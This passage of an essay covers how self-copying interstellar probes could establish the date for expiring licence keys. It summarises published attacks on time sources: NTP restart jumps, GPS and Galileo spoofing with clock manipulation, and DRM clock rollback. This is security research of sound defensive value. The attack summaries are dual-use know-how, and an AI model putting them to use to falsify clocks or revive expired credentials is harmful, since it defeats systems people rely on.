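A probe's position also affects where it sees the stars. NASA's New Horizons, which flew past Pluto in 2015, has given the only demonstration of this so far on a craft headed for interstellar space. In April 2020, at 47 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, it photographed Proxima Centauri and another nearby star, Wolf 359. They appeared 32.4 and 15.7 arcseconds from where telescopes on Earth saw them.

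In *A Demonstration of Interstellar Navigation Using New Horizons*, Lauer, Munro and colleagues (2025) used the shifts to locate the spacecraft. The catalogue gives a star's position in three dimensions and the photograph gives its direction, so the spacecraft lies on a known line through the star. Two stars give two lines, and the spacecraft is where they cross. Because of measurement errors, the lines missed each other by 0.13 astronomical units (au), so Lauer and colleagues took the best-fitting point. It was 0.35 au from the true position, which NASA knew from radio tracking, even though the telescope's mirror was only 20.9 cm across.

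They used the known date, rather than solving for it, to carry the two stars' positions forward 4.3 years from the catalogue's reference date. But their figures are enough to calculate the effect of a wrong date. The two stars move sideways by about 5 and 11 au a year, in different directions, so a date one year out would have made the lines miss each other by about 9 au. The lines cross exactly at a date about five days from the true one, and the expected error is about 20 days. Each photograph gives two angles, so two photographs give the four measurements needed to solve for three coordinates and a date.

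### How fast a catalogue ages

The positions Lauer and colleagues used came from Gaia, a European Space Agency telescope that mapped the sky from 2014 to 2025. Gaia's fourth data release, published on 2 December 2026, is based on 66 months of observations and covers 2.8 billion objects, about two billion of which have high-quality data (Panyos, 2026, *Gaia unveils two-billion-star map of our galaxy and beyond*).

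Gaia's third data release gives Proxima Centauri's proper motion to within 0.03 to 0.05 milliarcseconds a year. *Joint RV-Astrometric Analysis of two-planet system HD 65216* (2026) expected such errors to shrink by a factor of 2.8 in the fourth release. Sahlmann (2025), in *The ESA Gaia mission and its promise for cool giant planets*, reported that the fourth release's proper motions were as accurate as predicted for stars of every brightness. An error of 0.02 milliarcseconds a year is therefore a fair round figure for that release.

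The error in a star's predicted position grows in proportion to time. After 1,000 years, 0.02 milliarcseconds a year has grown to 0.02 arcseconds. For a star that moves one arcsecond a year, that is an error of 0.02 years, or about a week. In general, the catalogue's contribution to the error in the date after T years is

T × (error in proper motion) / (proper motion)

For the same star it would be three weeks after a 3,000-year flight, and it would take 50,000 years to reach one year.

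An unseen companion can cause a much larger error. Jupiter's pull moves the Sun at about 12 metres per second, first one way and then the other, over twelve years. An observer at another star who watched the Sun for five and a half years could mistake part of that motion for steady drift. If the star's true speed is 30 km/s, an error of 12 metres per second puts the date off by 1.2 years after 3,000 years, and a companion star could cause a far larger error. Gaia's fourth release uses a binary-star model where that fits better, according to ESA's *Gaia DR4 content*. Comparing releases can also reveal companions. In simulations of the star HD 65216, which has two known planets, 94.8% of the possible orbits made its proper motion differ detectably between the third and fourth releases. The origin could leave stars that show such a difference out of the probe's catalogue.

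### The sky from 300 light-years away

A probe 300 light-years away sees a different sky, and has to calculate it. If a star was at position P on the reference date and moves with velocity V, then after T years the probe sees it in the direction of

P + V T − X

where X is the probe's own position. T has to stop at the moment the light left the star, so an error of a light-year in the probe's position can shift the date by a year, as it does with pulsars.

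V must include the star's speed towards or away from the origin. This motion barely changes the star's position in the origin's sky, but the probe may see it as sideways motion. Astronomers get this speed from the star's spectrum, and Gaia's fourth release has spectrograph results for 312 million objects. Even from Earth, a star's proper motion is only approximately constant. Baiget Orts had to leave two very near stars, Alpha Centauri and Keid, out of the longitude calculation because their apparent motion changes enough over 2,500 years to shift the calculated date by centuries.

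Distances are the weakest part of the catalogue. Gaia measures them by parallax, the yearly wobble in a star's apparent position as the telescope travels round the Sun. For a star 300 light-years from the origin, a parallax error of 0.02 milliarcseconds puts the distance off by half a light-year. If the probe is 10 light-years from that star, the star could appear three degrees from its predicted place. At two arcseconds a year, it would take more than 5,000 years to move that far.

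An error in the star's distance, or in its speed towards or away from the origin, shifts its predicted position along one known line in the probe's sky. The probe can therefore use the star's observed position along that line to correct the distance, and its position across the line to find the date.

The stars nearest to the origin are not the best for telling the date. The table assumes that the stars move sideways at 30 km/s as seen from both places, that the flight lasts 3,000 years, and that position errors are 0.18 arcseconds, as they were for six combined New Horizons images.

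| Star | Motion seen from the origin | Motion seen from the probe | Date error from the catalogue | Date error from the probe's camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light-years from the origin | 2.1″ a year | 0.07″ a year | 11 days | 2.6 years |
| Halfway | 0.14″ a year | 0.14″ a year | 5 months | 1.3 years |
| 10 light-years from the probe | 0.07″ a year | 2.1″ a year | 10 months | 1 month |

The position of a single star close to the probe would give the date within the one-year tolerance of 50-year keys. A hundred such stars would reduce the error to about a month if their errors were independent. That is far more accurate than dating by the Crab's spin over the same 3,000 years.

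### Orbits that repeat

Two stars that circle each other, or a planet that circles its star, also keep time while the probe has no power. If the period is P and the orbit was at its starting point on date t₀, the date is

t₀ + (n + φ) P

where φ is the fraction of the current orbit completed and n is the number of whole orbits before it. The probe can observe φ but not n. It needs a rough date, correct to within half a period, to choose the right n. Barron and colleagues suggested the same combination for old photographs, with proper motions to find the approximate date and stars of regularly varying brightness to narrow it down.

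The two main stars of Alpha Centauri, for example, circle each other in about 80 years. A probe that already knew the date to within 40 years could tell which orbit the stars were on, and measuring their positions to a hundredth of an orbit would then give the date to within ten months. But an error in the period adds up with each orbit. For the date to be accurate to within a year after 3,000 years, the origin would have to know the 80-year period to within ten days. From 300 light-years away, the two stars would also appear only about a quarter of an arcsecond apart, too close for a telescope like the one on New Horizons to separate.

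Planets around the probe's own star are easier to use. A planet with a 12-year orbit moves 30 degrees a year, so even a poor camera could find the date within the orbit to a few days. Two planets with periods of 12 and 29 years return to the same arrangement only every 348 years, so the probe could recover the date after an 80-year power failure without any other clock. Its predictions would have to include the planets' pull on one another. A newly built copy would depend on its parent's dated record of the planets, whereas the star catalogue comes from the origin.

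### What the probe needs

New Horizons measured its two stars against distant stars in the same photographs, because those stars had hardly shifted. This would not work for a probe 300 light-years out, because a star 3,000 light-years away can shift by up to six degrees. Quasars, the bright centres of remote galaxies, are better reference points. A quasar a billion light-years away would shift by at most 0.06 arcseconds, and Gaia's fourth release lists 5.4 million candidates. Most are faint, so the probe would need long exposures or a larger telescope.

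The probe's own motion also shifts the stars' apparent positions, by up to 20 arcseconds at 30 km/s and by nearly six degrees at a tenth of the speed of light. Lauer and colleagues could ignore this because stars close together on the sky shift almost equally. A probe that measures wide angles has to solve for its velocity at the same time.

Brightness limits the choice of stars. From 300 light-years away, Proxima Centauri would look about 5,000 times fainter than it does from Earth, but a star like the Sun would still be easy to photograph. The very brightest stars overload detectors, so Gaia needed a special observing mode for them. Its fourth release gives positions and motions for 49 of the brightest 51.

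The probe also has to know how far it is from the origin. If it has settled at a star in the catalogue, the half-light-year error in that star's distance makes the date uncertain by about half a year. Comparing many stars would reduce that uncertainty.

Finally, the catalogue must survive thousands of years without accidental corruption. A catalogue of ten thousand stars, with three numbers for each star's position and three for its velocity, takes up about half a megabyte, so a probe could store many copies and check each against the origin's signature.

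## How could an attacker falsify the date?

A probe can get an accurate date from the stars only if the light in its camera really comes from them. A thief with a stolen key has reasons to make that date too early or too late.

An attacker can make an expired key valid again by setting a probe's clock back. Suppose a thief holds the issuing key for the years 3000 to 3050 and the true year is 3300. If the thief can set the probes' clocks back to 3020 and hold them there, the key works indefinitely, and its expiry no longer limits the exposure window to 50 years.

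Setting the clock forward makes honest licences expire early, which stops copying. It can also make a key valid too early. Suppose a thief beside the probes in 3300 steals only the key for years 3950 to 4000. The origin's revocation arrives in 3910, so the key should never work. But if the thief can move the clocks forward by 650 years, the probes accept forged licences for the next 50 years, and the revocation arrives more than five centuries too late.

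### Attacks on network time

Most computers get the date over the internet through the Network Time Protocol (NTP), in which a client asks a server for the time and corrects its clock. Few of these messages are authenticated. *Attacking the Network Time Protocol* (Malhotra, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) examines what an attacker who intercepts the traffic can do to ntpd, the standard client program.

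ntpd quits if a server tells it to change the clock by more than 1,000 seconds, about 16 minutes. An attacker can stay under that limit by moving the clock in small steps, but shifting it by one year takes about 33,000 steps and at least 114 days. Attacking at a restart is much faster. Many systems run ntpd with an option that lets it accept any date when it first starts, because the clock may have drifted while the machine was off. In tests, two versions accepted a single jump of ten years in either direction. The client's messages show when it has just started, so the attacker knows when to act. A probe that has just regained power is in the same position.

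Malhotra and colleagues explain that a client whose clock is set back to mid-2014 could accept the more than 100,000 certificates that their owners revoked because of Heartbleed, since the attacker can usually get round the revocation check as well. Selvi had already demonstrated some attacks of this kind. An attacker can also set a clock forward to make valid signatures look expired. Signatures in DNSSEC last no more than about a month, so a resolver whose clock jumps ahead by more than that rejects them all and cuts its users off from every protected domain.

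An attacker can also move a clock forward and then back. Software that checks internet routing, for example, stores the number of the latest signed list it has seen and rejects older lists. If an attacker sets its clock forward, the software discards that number as out of date, and it then accepts an old list when the clock is set back. A probe can resist this attack if its record of the lowest-numbered issuing key it still accepts never expires.

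Authenticating the messages helps only in part. In *The Impact of DNS Insecurity on Time*, Jeitner, Shulman and Waidner (2020) shifted the clocks of clients whose traffic they could not see, using weaknesses in the domain name system to redirect the clients to servers the researchers controlled. The attack also worked against Chronos, an improved client meant to resist interception. Perry, Rozen-Schiff and Schapira point out in *A Devil of a Time* that authentication does not protect against a malicious time server. The attack most relevant to probes, described in the abstract of Malhotra's UConn talk *Network Time Protocol*, targets NTP's broadcast mode, in which servers send out authenticated times and clients only listen. An attacker who replays old broadcasts can keep such a client stuck indefinitely.

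### False satellite signals

Satellite navigation also supplies the time. Each satellite broadcasts its clock reading, and a receiver that picks up signals from four satellites can work out both its position and the time. Older civilian signals are entirely public, so anyone can imitate them.

*A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (Baweja, 2026) analyses a recording from JammerTest 2024, a campaign in Norway that exposed commercial receivers to false signals. The attack put one receiver's time off by about a millisecond while the receiver reported an accuracy of 51 nanoseconds or better. Its calculated position hardly changed, because the false signals shifted the timing of all the satellites together. Baweja argues that a receiver can't limit the error at all if it steers its clock by the satellites and then checks them against that clock, because the clock follows a slow enough attack.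 Comparing the satellites with one another revealed the attack about four minutes before it was complete.

In The Star's *GPS spoofers 'hack time' on commercial airlines, researchers say* (2024), the security specialist Ken Munro described a GPS spoofing incident in which an airliner's clocks suddenly jumped forward by years. The plane lost its encrypted communications and stayed on the ground for weeks while engineers reset its systems by hand.

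Europe's Galileo satellites authenticate their messages with a check code, and each satellite publishes the key for that code only later. Once the key is public, anyone can use it to forge old messages, so the receiver needs its own clock to reject messages that arrive too late. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked that clock and the satellite signal together in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*. A Septentrio receiver rejected a recorded signal replayed more than 30 seconds late, but it accepted one 150 seconds old when they also falsified the network time that set its clock. Under the same combined attack, a u-blox receiver accepted a signal more than two days old. Both receivers indicated that authentication had succeeded.

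Wang and colleagues then used published keys to forge signals that made the u-blox receiver report places of their choosing and dates as early as August 2023. They could not choose a future date because the satellites had not yet released the keys for it. The equipment worked reliably only within about four metres, although a stronger transmitter would reach further.

Some attacks delay genuine messages without changing them. In *Cryptography Is Not Enough*, Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues (2022) received satellite signals near the victim and retransmitted them within 24 milliseconds, with a different delay for each satellite. Using less than $1,500 of radio equipment, they made receivers report positions that were wrong by up to about 4,000 km. The receivers did not check signatures, but the signals would have passed a check because their contents were genuine and they arrived too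 soon for the late-release rule to matter. If an attacker delays every satellite's signal equally, the receiver still calculates the correct position, but its clock is set behind the true time.

Engineers have responded by authenticating the ranging signal as well as the message. *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution* (2026) reports the first measurement of time from an authenticated civilian signal of this kind. Only two satellites transmit it so far, and at most one is in view, so the receiver must already know its position. Anderson (2025), in *World's First Authenticated Satellite Pseudorange from Orbit*, describes a similar commercial signal with secret, unpredictable changes. An attacker can still read the changes as they arrive and retransmit them, a weakness that Anderson considers fundamental to any ranging service. The Aerospace Corporation's catalogue entry *Spoofing*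 (2022) therefore advises spacecraft designers to combine authenticated signals with other sources of time.

### Rented films and timed software

People who rent films or software have the same motive as the thief, on a smaller scale, and they own the device. A patent text from the European Patent Office describes the basic method. The user buys a short subscription, downloads the content, disconnects from the internet and sets the clock back to a date when the subscription was valid.

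The usual defence is to store the latest date the device has seen and refuse to run if the clock shows an earlier one. Microsoft's *PlayReady Trusted Clocks* calls this an anti-rollback clock, and devices without some trusted clock may not handle licences that expire. But the user can defeat a stored date by restoring an old copy of it. Microsoft's *Best Practices for License Policies* gives an example in which a user saves the whole licence store, later sets the clock back and restores the saved copy, leaving no record of the later date on the device.

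Microsoft recommends giving each licence a start date as well as an end date, so that no single clock setting makes them all valid. Period keys work the same way, since a probe whose clock is set back to 3020 accepts only the key for 3000 to 3050. This limits the damage a thief can do with a large collection of old keys, although one key is enough for an attack.

Storing the latest date also has a drawback. Hybrid Helix's *What happens to a time-limited LDK license when the clock is changed?* explains that if somebody sets a computer's clock to a future date, its printing software uses that date as its new baseline. Correcting the clock by more than 24 hours then stops the software from running. A probe that stored a false date of 3950 would refuse valid licences for centuries.

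Cisco Talos' *Old certificate new signature* describes a related fraud that doesn't involve changing the computer's clock. Windows still accepted certain drivers signed with certificates from before 29 July 2015. Attackers signed thousands of malicious drivers with stolen, expired certificates, backdated the signatures, and distributed the drivers. Probes avoid this fraud by checking the key against the day of copying.

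### What an attacker would have to control

Nobody has attacked a probe, so the cases on Earth are evidence only about the parts of a probe that work like the systems in those cases. Claims about the other parts are based on calculation or conjecture.

| Source of the date | What the attacker must control | Which way the date can move | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock and saved date | The probe's power or memory | Either way | Tests on computers |
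| Date from the parent | The parent or any ancestor | Either way | Conjecture |
| Pulsar detector | A source near the detector, and a screen to block the real pulsar | Either way | Calculation |
| Star camera | The view from every camera | Either way | Conjecture |
| Star catalogue and pulsar models | The stored files, or the key that signs them | Either way | Reasoning from how the date is calculated |
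| Signed time messages | The radio link | Back only | Proof, and tests on receivers |
| Signed time messages | The key that signs them | Forward | Reasoning from the proof |

A clock sealed inside the probe accepts no outside commands, but an attacker could falsify the date if the probe corrects its clock using an outside signal, as satellite receivers do. The makers can limit the size of these corrections. If they know that the clock gains or loses at most one part in 3,000, the verifier can reject any faster change, and an attacker would need 3,000 years to shift the date by one year.

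The cap doesn't work after a power failure, because the probe doesn't know how long it was off. An attacker who can interrupt its power, or is willing to wait for a fault, would therefore do best to attack at the restart. The probe should keep its last saved date in a counter that physically cannot count down, so nobody can restore an older date. The clock will then be slow by only the length of the outage. The parent's date has no such protection, because a new copy has no earlier reading to compare it with.

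### An imitation pulsar

Pulsar signals carry no signature, and their useful regularity also makes them easy to copy. *Pulsar Selection Criteria and Performance Evaluation of Autonomous X-ray Pulsar Navigation Systems* (2026) describes their pulse shapes as highly stable and predictable, and *Autonomous Spacecraft Navigation With Pulsars* reproduces the X-ray shapes with sums of simple curves. An attacker could program those curves into an X-ray source.

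Little has been published about this risk. *Pulsar Positioning System* (2017) describes pulsars as very difficult to jam. *Unlocking the hidden potential of pulsar astronomy* (2025) says that people cannot interfere with the stars, but that "their signals could potentially be spoofed". Nobody appears to have published a design or a test of an imitation pulsar, so the calculation below is rough.

The NICER telescope caught about one photon from the pulsar B1937+21 every three seconds. An attacker could deliver photons at that rate to a detector with a collecting area of 0.2 square metres, about the size of NICER's, from 1,000 km away. A source shining equally in all directions would need about three milliwatts of X-rays, roughly the power of a laser pointer. Matching the Crab, which is thousands of times brighter, would take something like ten watts.

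The Crab is also the only pulsar the attacker has to imitate, because the millisecond pulsars are used only to measure the probe's velocity. To make the date 100 years too early, the imitation would have to emit about 1.2 more pulses per second than the real star, an increase of 4%. Some systems rely on the Crab even more. In an early test, China's XPNAV-1 satellite used that pulsar alone to find its position to within 38.4 km on average.

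If an attacker faked the Crab pulsar's X-ray pulses, the real ones would still arrive, and a detector that looked for a second set would find both. With radio waves, an attacker between the probe and the source can cancel the original signal by transmitting an inverted copy. Researchers have demonstrated this in a laboratory with satellite signals. No known technique cancels X-ray photons from a star in this way, so the attacker would have to block the real pulses with a screen in front of the detector.

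The probe can also detect a nearby imitation pulsar by moving. If it moves one kilometre sideways relative to a source 1,000 km away, the source's direction changes by more than three arcminutes, whereas a real pulsar's does not change measurably. To hide this, the attacker would have to move the source in step with the probe. If the probe timed several young pulsars in different directions, the attacker would also have to build and steer an imitation of each.

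### A false sky

Anyone with a good star catalogue can easily compute how the sky looked 100 years ago, but showing that sky to a probe is much harder. The attacker could leave quasars and remote stars alone, since they hardly move, but would have to shift every fast-moving star by its own amount in its own direction. A star that moves 2.1 arcseconds a year would have to appear 210 arcseconds from its true position, and the attacker would also have to hide the real star.

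An attacker could falsify one camera's view by fixing a display over its lens. Several cameras facing different ways would need several displays, and each would have to adjust its picture whenever the probe turned. A lamp further away could imitate a star for more than one camera, but it would appear in a slightly different direction from each. Two cameras ten metres apart that measure positions to 0.1 arcseconds would reveal any false star closer than about 20,000 km.

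An attacker who can reach the probe's wiring would instead feed the verifier old pictures. The attacker in the running example can only transmit, so it cannot do this, but the assumption that the verifier works as designed must also cover the cables to its cameras.

### Changing the catalogue instead of the sky

The probe calculates how long the stars have moved since the catalogue's reference date, then adds that time to the reference date. If an attacker changes the reference date in the file from year 0 to year −100, every star still fits equally well, but the calculated date is 100 years too early. The pulsar models also have a reference date, and *Characterization of Pulsar Sources for X-ray Navigation* (2017) notes that the whole method depends on how well such models predict future pulses.

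The origin's signature on these files guards against this, provided the verifier checks it each time it uses them. The Crab's behaviour is hard to predict, so the origin might send better models later, and these updates need the same protection. They should be signed with the root key or a separate key. If the issuing key could sign them, a thief who stole it could forge both the licence and the date that makes it valid.

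A thief can still block the updates. The probe then has to use an old model of the Crab, which in the earlier example gave a date 182 years too early after 3,000 years. The origin doesn't sign the probe's own records, such as its measurement of the Crab on arrival, so they are only as trustworthy as the probe's memory. In a new copy, they also depend on whether its parent can be trusted.

### What a signed date proves

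The origin could regularly broadcast a signed message that says nothing except the date of signing, t. Suppose a probe at distance d receives one. Light needs d/c years to cover the distance, and someone may have recorded the message and held it for a further h years. The true date on arrival is

T = t + d/c + h

The probe knows t and d but not h. Since h cannot be negative,

T ≥ t + d/c

A message signed in 2720 proves to a probe 300 light-years away that the year is at least 3020. If the probe's clock reads 3010, it is at least ten years slow. If the clock reads 3050, the message neither confirms nor contradicts it. If a thief replays the message in 3400, it still proves only that the year is at least 3020. This lower bound also holds if the message is relayed, because no route is shorter than the straight line.

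*Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization* (Narula and Humphreys, 2017) proves that any receiver of one-way time signals can't distinguish an attacker's delay from an error in its own clock. Signatures don't help, because a delayed message still has a valid signature. To make a signed message arrive early, an attacker would have to forge it or send it faster than light. By the same proof, pulsars are weaker evidence than signed messages, because an attacker can predict the pulses and so send them early as well as late.

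The probes' lower limit on the date is reliable only if the signer of the time messages is honest. A thief with the key for those messages could sign one dated 3950 and make the probes accept a date that is too late, so this key should be separate from the issuing key. A licence's start date can't prove the current date, because the origin signs licences centuries ahead. Micali's renewal tokens can serve as proof if the origin releases each one only on its due date. A token's arrival then proves that the current date is at least the due date plus the light delay.

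Requiring each message to mention a recent unpredictable event guards against messages signed far in advance, just as a newspaper in a photograph proves that nobody took the picture before that day. Suppose a thief briefly had the time key in 3050 and signed messages with dates up to 3950. If every genuine message has to name the latest supernova the origin has seen, the thief can't name the ones seen after 3050. The probe can always check the claim, because light from the supernova reaches it no later than the origin's message does. Supernovae in our galaxy are rare, but telescopes find thousands a year in other galaxies.

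A probe can also use a supernova to correct a fast clock. If the probe recorded its clock reading when it saw the supernova, and a later message from the origin gives the date the supernova was seen there, the probe can calculate the true date of its own sighting. It then adds the time its clock has counted since. This works however late the message arrives, but only if the clock has kept running.

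### Why nothing received rules out a later date

A probe could hold exactly the same messages in 3400 as it did in 3020, so no set of messages can prove that the date is no later than the probe's estimate. Photographs of the stars do give an upper limit on the date, but relying on it means judging that nobody has falsified the view.

Asking a question gets round the problem at a price. The probe sends a random number to a station, which signs it together with the date t. The answer can't be older than the question. If the probe counts E years between the two, the true date lies between

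t + d/c and t + E − d/c

If the station answers promptly, the wait E is twice the light delay, and the upper and lower limits on the date are the same. The wait is ten years for a station five light-years away and 600 years for the origin. *Encryption is Futile* (2018) concludes that network clocks can be very precise or secure against delay attacks, but not both. This matters little to a probe that needs only the right year. The upper limit depends on the probe's own measurement of E, so it will be too early if the probe's clock stopped during the wait.

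### Holding a probe in the past

An attacker can exploit this gap without forging anything. Suppose a probe's clock fails in 3040 and restarts in 3300 from its last saved date. If the probe relies on signed messages to learn the date, the attacker only has to jam them to keep the probe counting from 3040. The probe would then accept the stolen key for 3000 to 3050 for another ten years, or longer if its clock keeps failing. Period keys are meant to work without messages from home, but a probe whose clock has stopped needs those messages to correct its date.

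Microsoft's *Time Restrictions* describes an optional grace period for older Windows Media players that lose track of the time. The player uses the last secure time it recorded as its best guess, and plays the content if that guess falls within the period. The same rule in a probe would help a thief, because it treats the earliest possible date as the actual date.

Withholding has to be nearly perfect, however, because a single recent message permanently raises the lower limit on the date. Suppose the origin sends one time message a year and a jammer has an independent 99% chance of blocking each one. The chance that none gets through in 100 years is 37%. With a message every month, it falls to about one in 170,000. A jammer close to the probe may do much better than 99%, and its failures may not be independent. Messages that neighbours relay from several directions are harder to block, and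 so are observations of the sky, which need no transmitter at home.

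## What should a probe do when its clocks disagree?

A probe under attack may have conflicting evidence about the date. Its clock may have restarted from an old saved date, and its pulsar detector may be picking up imitation signals while its star cameras still show the true sky. The signed messages it has received prove only that the date is no earlier than some year. The verifier has to use this evidence to decide whether a licence is in date. Since the 1980s, engineers have studied the similar problem of keeping the right time on a network when some of its clocks are faulty.

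### Intervals instead of dates

A probe can treat each clock reading as an interval that covers its margin of error. If the star cameras give 3250, give or take a year, the interval runs from 3249 to 3251. If every clock's interval contains the true time, so does their overlap, which is never longer than the shortest interval. *Maintaining the Time in a Distributed System* (Marzullo and Owicki, 1983) applies this method to time servers on a Xerox network. In one small test, the error grew ten times more slowly than if each server had copied the neighbour with the smallest stated error.

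A single wrong interval can eliminate the overlap or put it in the wrong place. Marzullo (1990), in *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors*, therefore assumes that at most f of the n sources are wrong, so the true value must lie in at least n − f of the intervals. The method returns everything between the earliest and latest points that meet this condition. Rushby (2002), in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, used a computer to check the proof that the result contains the true value whenever at most f sources are wrong.

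Suppose four sources give the intervals 3240–3290, 3245–3280, 3250–3254 and 3281–3300, and at most one is wrong. Three intervals overlap only from 3250 to 3254, so the date lies there and the fourth source must be wrong. If the fourth interval moves two years earlier, to 3279–3298, it overlaps the first two from 3279 to 3280. Either the third or the fourth source could then be wrong, and the method's answer jumps to 3250–3280. Rushby warns that such jumps could jolt a machine that steers by the result. A verifier only has to accept or refuse a licence, but an attacker who can shift one source slightly might widen the answer to span two key periods.

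The method also relies on every source having a correct error margin. One of Marzullo and Owicki's servers was set to allow for a clock drift of at most a second a day, but the actual drift was close to an hour a day. They also show that intervals can all overlap and still give the wrong time. For a probe, the Crab pulsar is the most likely source of this error because its slowing is so hard to predict.

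Margins also have to grow with time. *Synchronizing Time Servers* (Lamport, 1987) widens a computer's interval at the largest rate at which its clock can drift, until new time information arrives. If a probe's clock has lost power, its interval should have no upper limit. For example, if the clock restarts from a saved date of 3020, the verifier should read it as "3020 or later".

### How many clocks are enough?

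When several computers compare clocks, a faulty one can also mislead the others by showing them different times. *Synchronizing Clocks in the Presence of Faults* (Lamport and Melliar-Smith, 1985) gives an example with three computers. The first computer's clock reads 1:00 and the second's reads 2:00. The third is faulty, and shows 0:00 to the first and 3:00 to the second. Each good computer sees one clock an hour behind its own and one an hour ahead, so neither has a reason to move its clock towards the other's.

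Four computers can tolerate one such fault. Each sends its reading to the other three, which relay it to one another, so each of the three holds three copies and takes the middle value. If the sender is faulty, the other three work correctly and get the same three copies, so they choose the same value. If a relay is faulty, the other two copies are correct, so the middle value is too. In general, 3f + 1 computers can tolerate f arbitrary faults. Dolev, Halpern and Strong, in *On the possibility and impossibility of achieving clock synchronization*, prove that no method without authentication works once a third or more of the computers are faulty.

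If the computers sign their readings, 2f + 1 computers are enough, because a relay cannot alter a signed reading without detection. The two good computers in the example would show each other what the faulty one had signed and then choose the same value.

A single verifier that reads several sources has an easier task because it doesn't have to agree with other verifiers. *Fault-Tolerant External Clock Synchronization* proves that following an outside time standard takes at least 2F + 1 reference servers if F of them can fail arbitrarily. Three sources can therefore tolerate one false source, and five can tolerate two. Marzullo's method needs four sources to tolerate one false source that can also claim an enormous margin of error, because with only three, that source could make the answer too vague to use.

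The 3f + 1 rule matters again if neighbouring probes pool their dates, because a thief who controlled one probe could send each neighbour a different date. Signatures help with that, but a signature on a pulsar reading proves which detector made it, not that the pulses came from a star.

### Catching a false time server

The Roughtime protocol lets a computer prove that a time server gave a false time. In *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026), the computer sends a random number to one server, which signs it together with the time and a margin of error. The computer then hashes that reply with a new random number and sends the result to the next server, so each signed reply proves that it came after the one before.

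The computer asks at least three servers run by different parties for the time, then asks them again in the same order. If a later reply gives an earlier time, beyond the margins of error, at least one server must be wrong, and anyone can check the chain of replies. The second round can catch a false future date from the last server, because no reply follows it in the first round.

The IETF's steering group approved the nineteenth draft of Roughtime in March 2026 as an Experimental document, which is not a standard, and the draft was with the editors at the end of that month. Ira's mailing-list post *Document Action* (2026) describes the protocol as accurate to about ten seconds and already in wide use by cloud services. The protocol leaves open who keeps the list of trusted servers. In the IETF's ballot record for *Roughtime* (2026), the reviewer Roman Danyliw says the draft calls this essential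 but gives implementers nothing to act on. Ladd and Dansarie say the protocol's signature scheme will not withstand attacks by quantum computers, which is a serious limit for a machine that must work for millennia.

A probe could question stations at other stars in the same way, but slowly. If three stations are each five light-years away, the two rounds take 60 years, longer than a 50-year key lasts. The proof can still be passed on, and any probe that received the chain could stop trusting the stations in it without asking the origin.

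### Which assumptions fail for a probe?

Marzullo's method assumes that the sources fail independently. Reilly (2019), in *Network Time Protocol BCP*, likewise advises operators to use different kinds of reference clock. A probe's pulsar detector and star cameras look like different kinds, but they have a lot in common:

- **Position.** If the probe is half a light-year from where it believes it is, both dates can be wrong by up to half a year, and in the same direction.
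- **Computer.** An attacker who gets into the machine that processes both readings can falsify them together.
- **Stored data.** If one file holds the reference date for both the star catalogue and the pulsar models, a single change shifts both results.

*Marching to Many Distant Drummers* proposes storing each time reading with an expression that lists the combinations of failures that could make it false. A verifier could then see that one broken computer could make both the pulsar date and the star date wrong, and count them as one source. Using separate computers and separate copies of the signed files would make them closer to two independent sources.

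Lamport and Melliar-Smith also assume that all the clocks start out roughly right, and they treat setting them initially as a separate problem. A probe that has just regained power, or a copy with a parent it may not be able to trust, faces exactly that problem.

Many methods also assume a limit on the total number of faults over a system's life. Barak, Halevi and colleagues, in *Clock synchronization with faults and recoveries*, call this assumption unrealistic and require only that fewer than a third of the machines are faulty at the same time. Over thousands of years every part of a probe will fail, so a repaired clock must be able to rejoin.

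A probe also can't safely assume that most of its sources are right. *NTP in real Life* cites a survey in which over 30% of the active top-level time servers were wrong by more than ten seconds, and a few by more than a year. Correct sources can also disagree if they follow different conventions. An early draft by Reilly describes the leap second of June 2015, which some operators spread out over time and others did not. Similarly, a probe's clock that still keeps onboard time and a star camera that uses the origin's calendar would differ by 15 years on arrival, even if both worked correctly.

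### Three rules for the licence check

Suppose the probe has a clock, a pulsar detector and star cameras, and the verifier must combine their three dates. It could take the median or the latest date, or allow copying only when all three agree within a tolerance.

| Rule | One source set back | One source set forward | False sources needed to revive an expired key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Almost no effect | Almost no effect | 2 |
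| Latest date | No effect | Honest licences fail, and a stolen key for a later period works early | 3 |
| All must agree | Copying stops | Copying stops | 3 |

Taking the median date protects the probe against any one false source, because the median is always either a correct date or between two correct dates. But anyone who controls two sources can choose the date. Taking the latest date is the natural defence against rollback, but it lets a single source that runs ahead make the probe's date too late.

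Requiring the clocks to agree is the easiest rule to disrupt, but an attacker who corrupts only one clock can do no more than pause copying. If a lapsed probe may resume later, a pause does far less harm than surplus probes, so agreement is the best of the three rules for copying. However, a broken instrument then stops an honest probe from copying until the probe builds a replacement.

The rule must also cover a source that gives no reading. Marzullo notes that if every failure is detectable, the system can drop the failed sensors and keep working with a single good one. This is sound for accidental failures but dangerous against an attacker, who could cover the camera lenses far more easily than fake the stars, leaving the probe to rely on its two remaining sources, both false. A missing star reading should therefore count as a disagreement.

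None of these rules makes the date exact. Let ε be the largest error that the accepted date can still have when the rule works. A thief can push the date forward by ε to use a stolen key before its period starts, and hold it back by ε to use the key after its period ends. The exposure window for one key therefore grows from u to

u + 2ε

With a 50-year period and an error of one year, the window is 52 years and the population can grow by a factor of 2.06. An error of three years increases the window to 56 years and the growth factor to 2.17.

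A tighter tolerance reduces ε only up to a point. If each correct source can be four months off, two of them can differ by eight months, so a tolerance below eight months would sometimes stop an honest probe. At eight months, a false reading within the tolerance can be a year from the true time, because the correct reading it is compared with may itself be four months off.

An example in Marzullo's paper suggests a way to remove the extra 2ε. A controller may add a catalyst only above a certain pressure, so it waits until every pressure in the measured interval is high enough. A probe could similarly copy only if every date in its interval falls within the key's period. As long as the interval contains the true date, a stolen key then works for no more than its 50 years. An honest probe loses a year or two at each end of the period, which overlapping renewals would cover.

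### A stored date that never moves back

A probe can save the date in a counter that cannot count down. Once it has recorded that the year 3050 has passed, it refuses the key for 3000 to 3050, even if its clock later shows an earlier date.

The ratchet also makes any false future date permanent. If an attacker even once gets the probe to record a date later than its last key's expiry, the probe will never copy itself again, even if every source is correct the next day. Daliot, Dolev and Parnas (2006) argue that a system should be able to resume after a major failure without outside help, and a plain ratchet prevents this.

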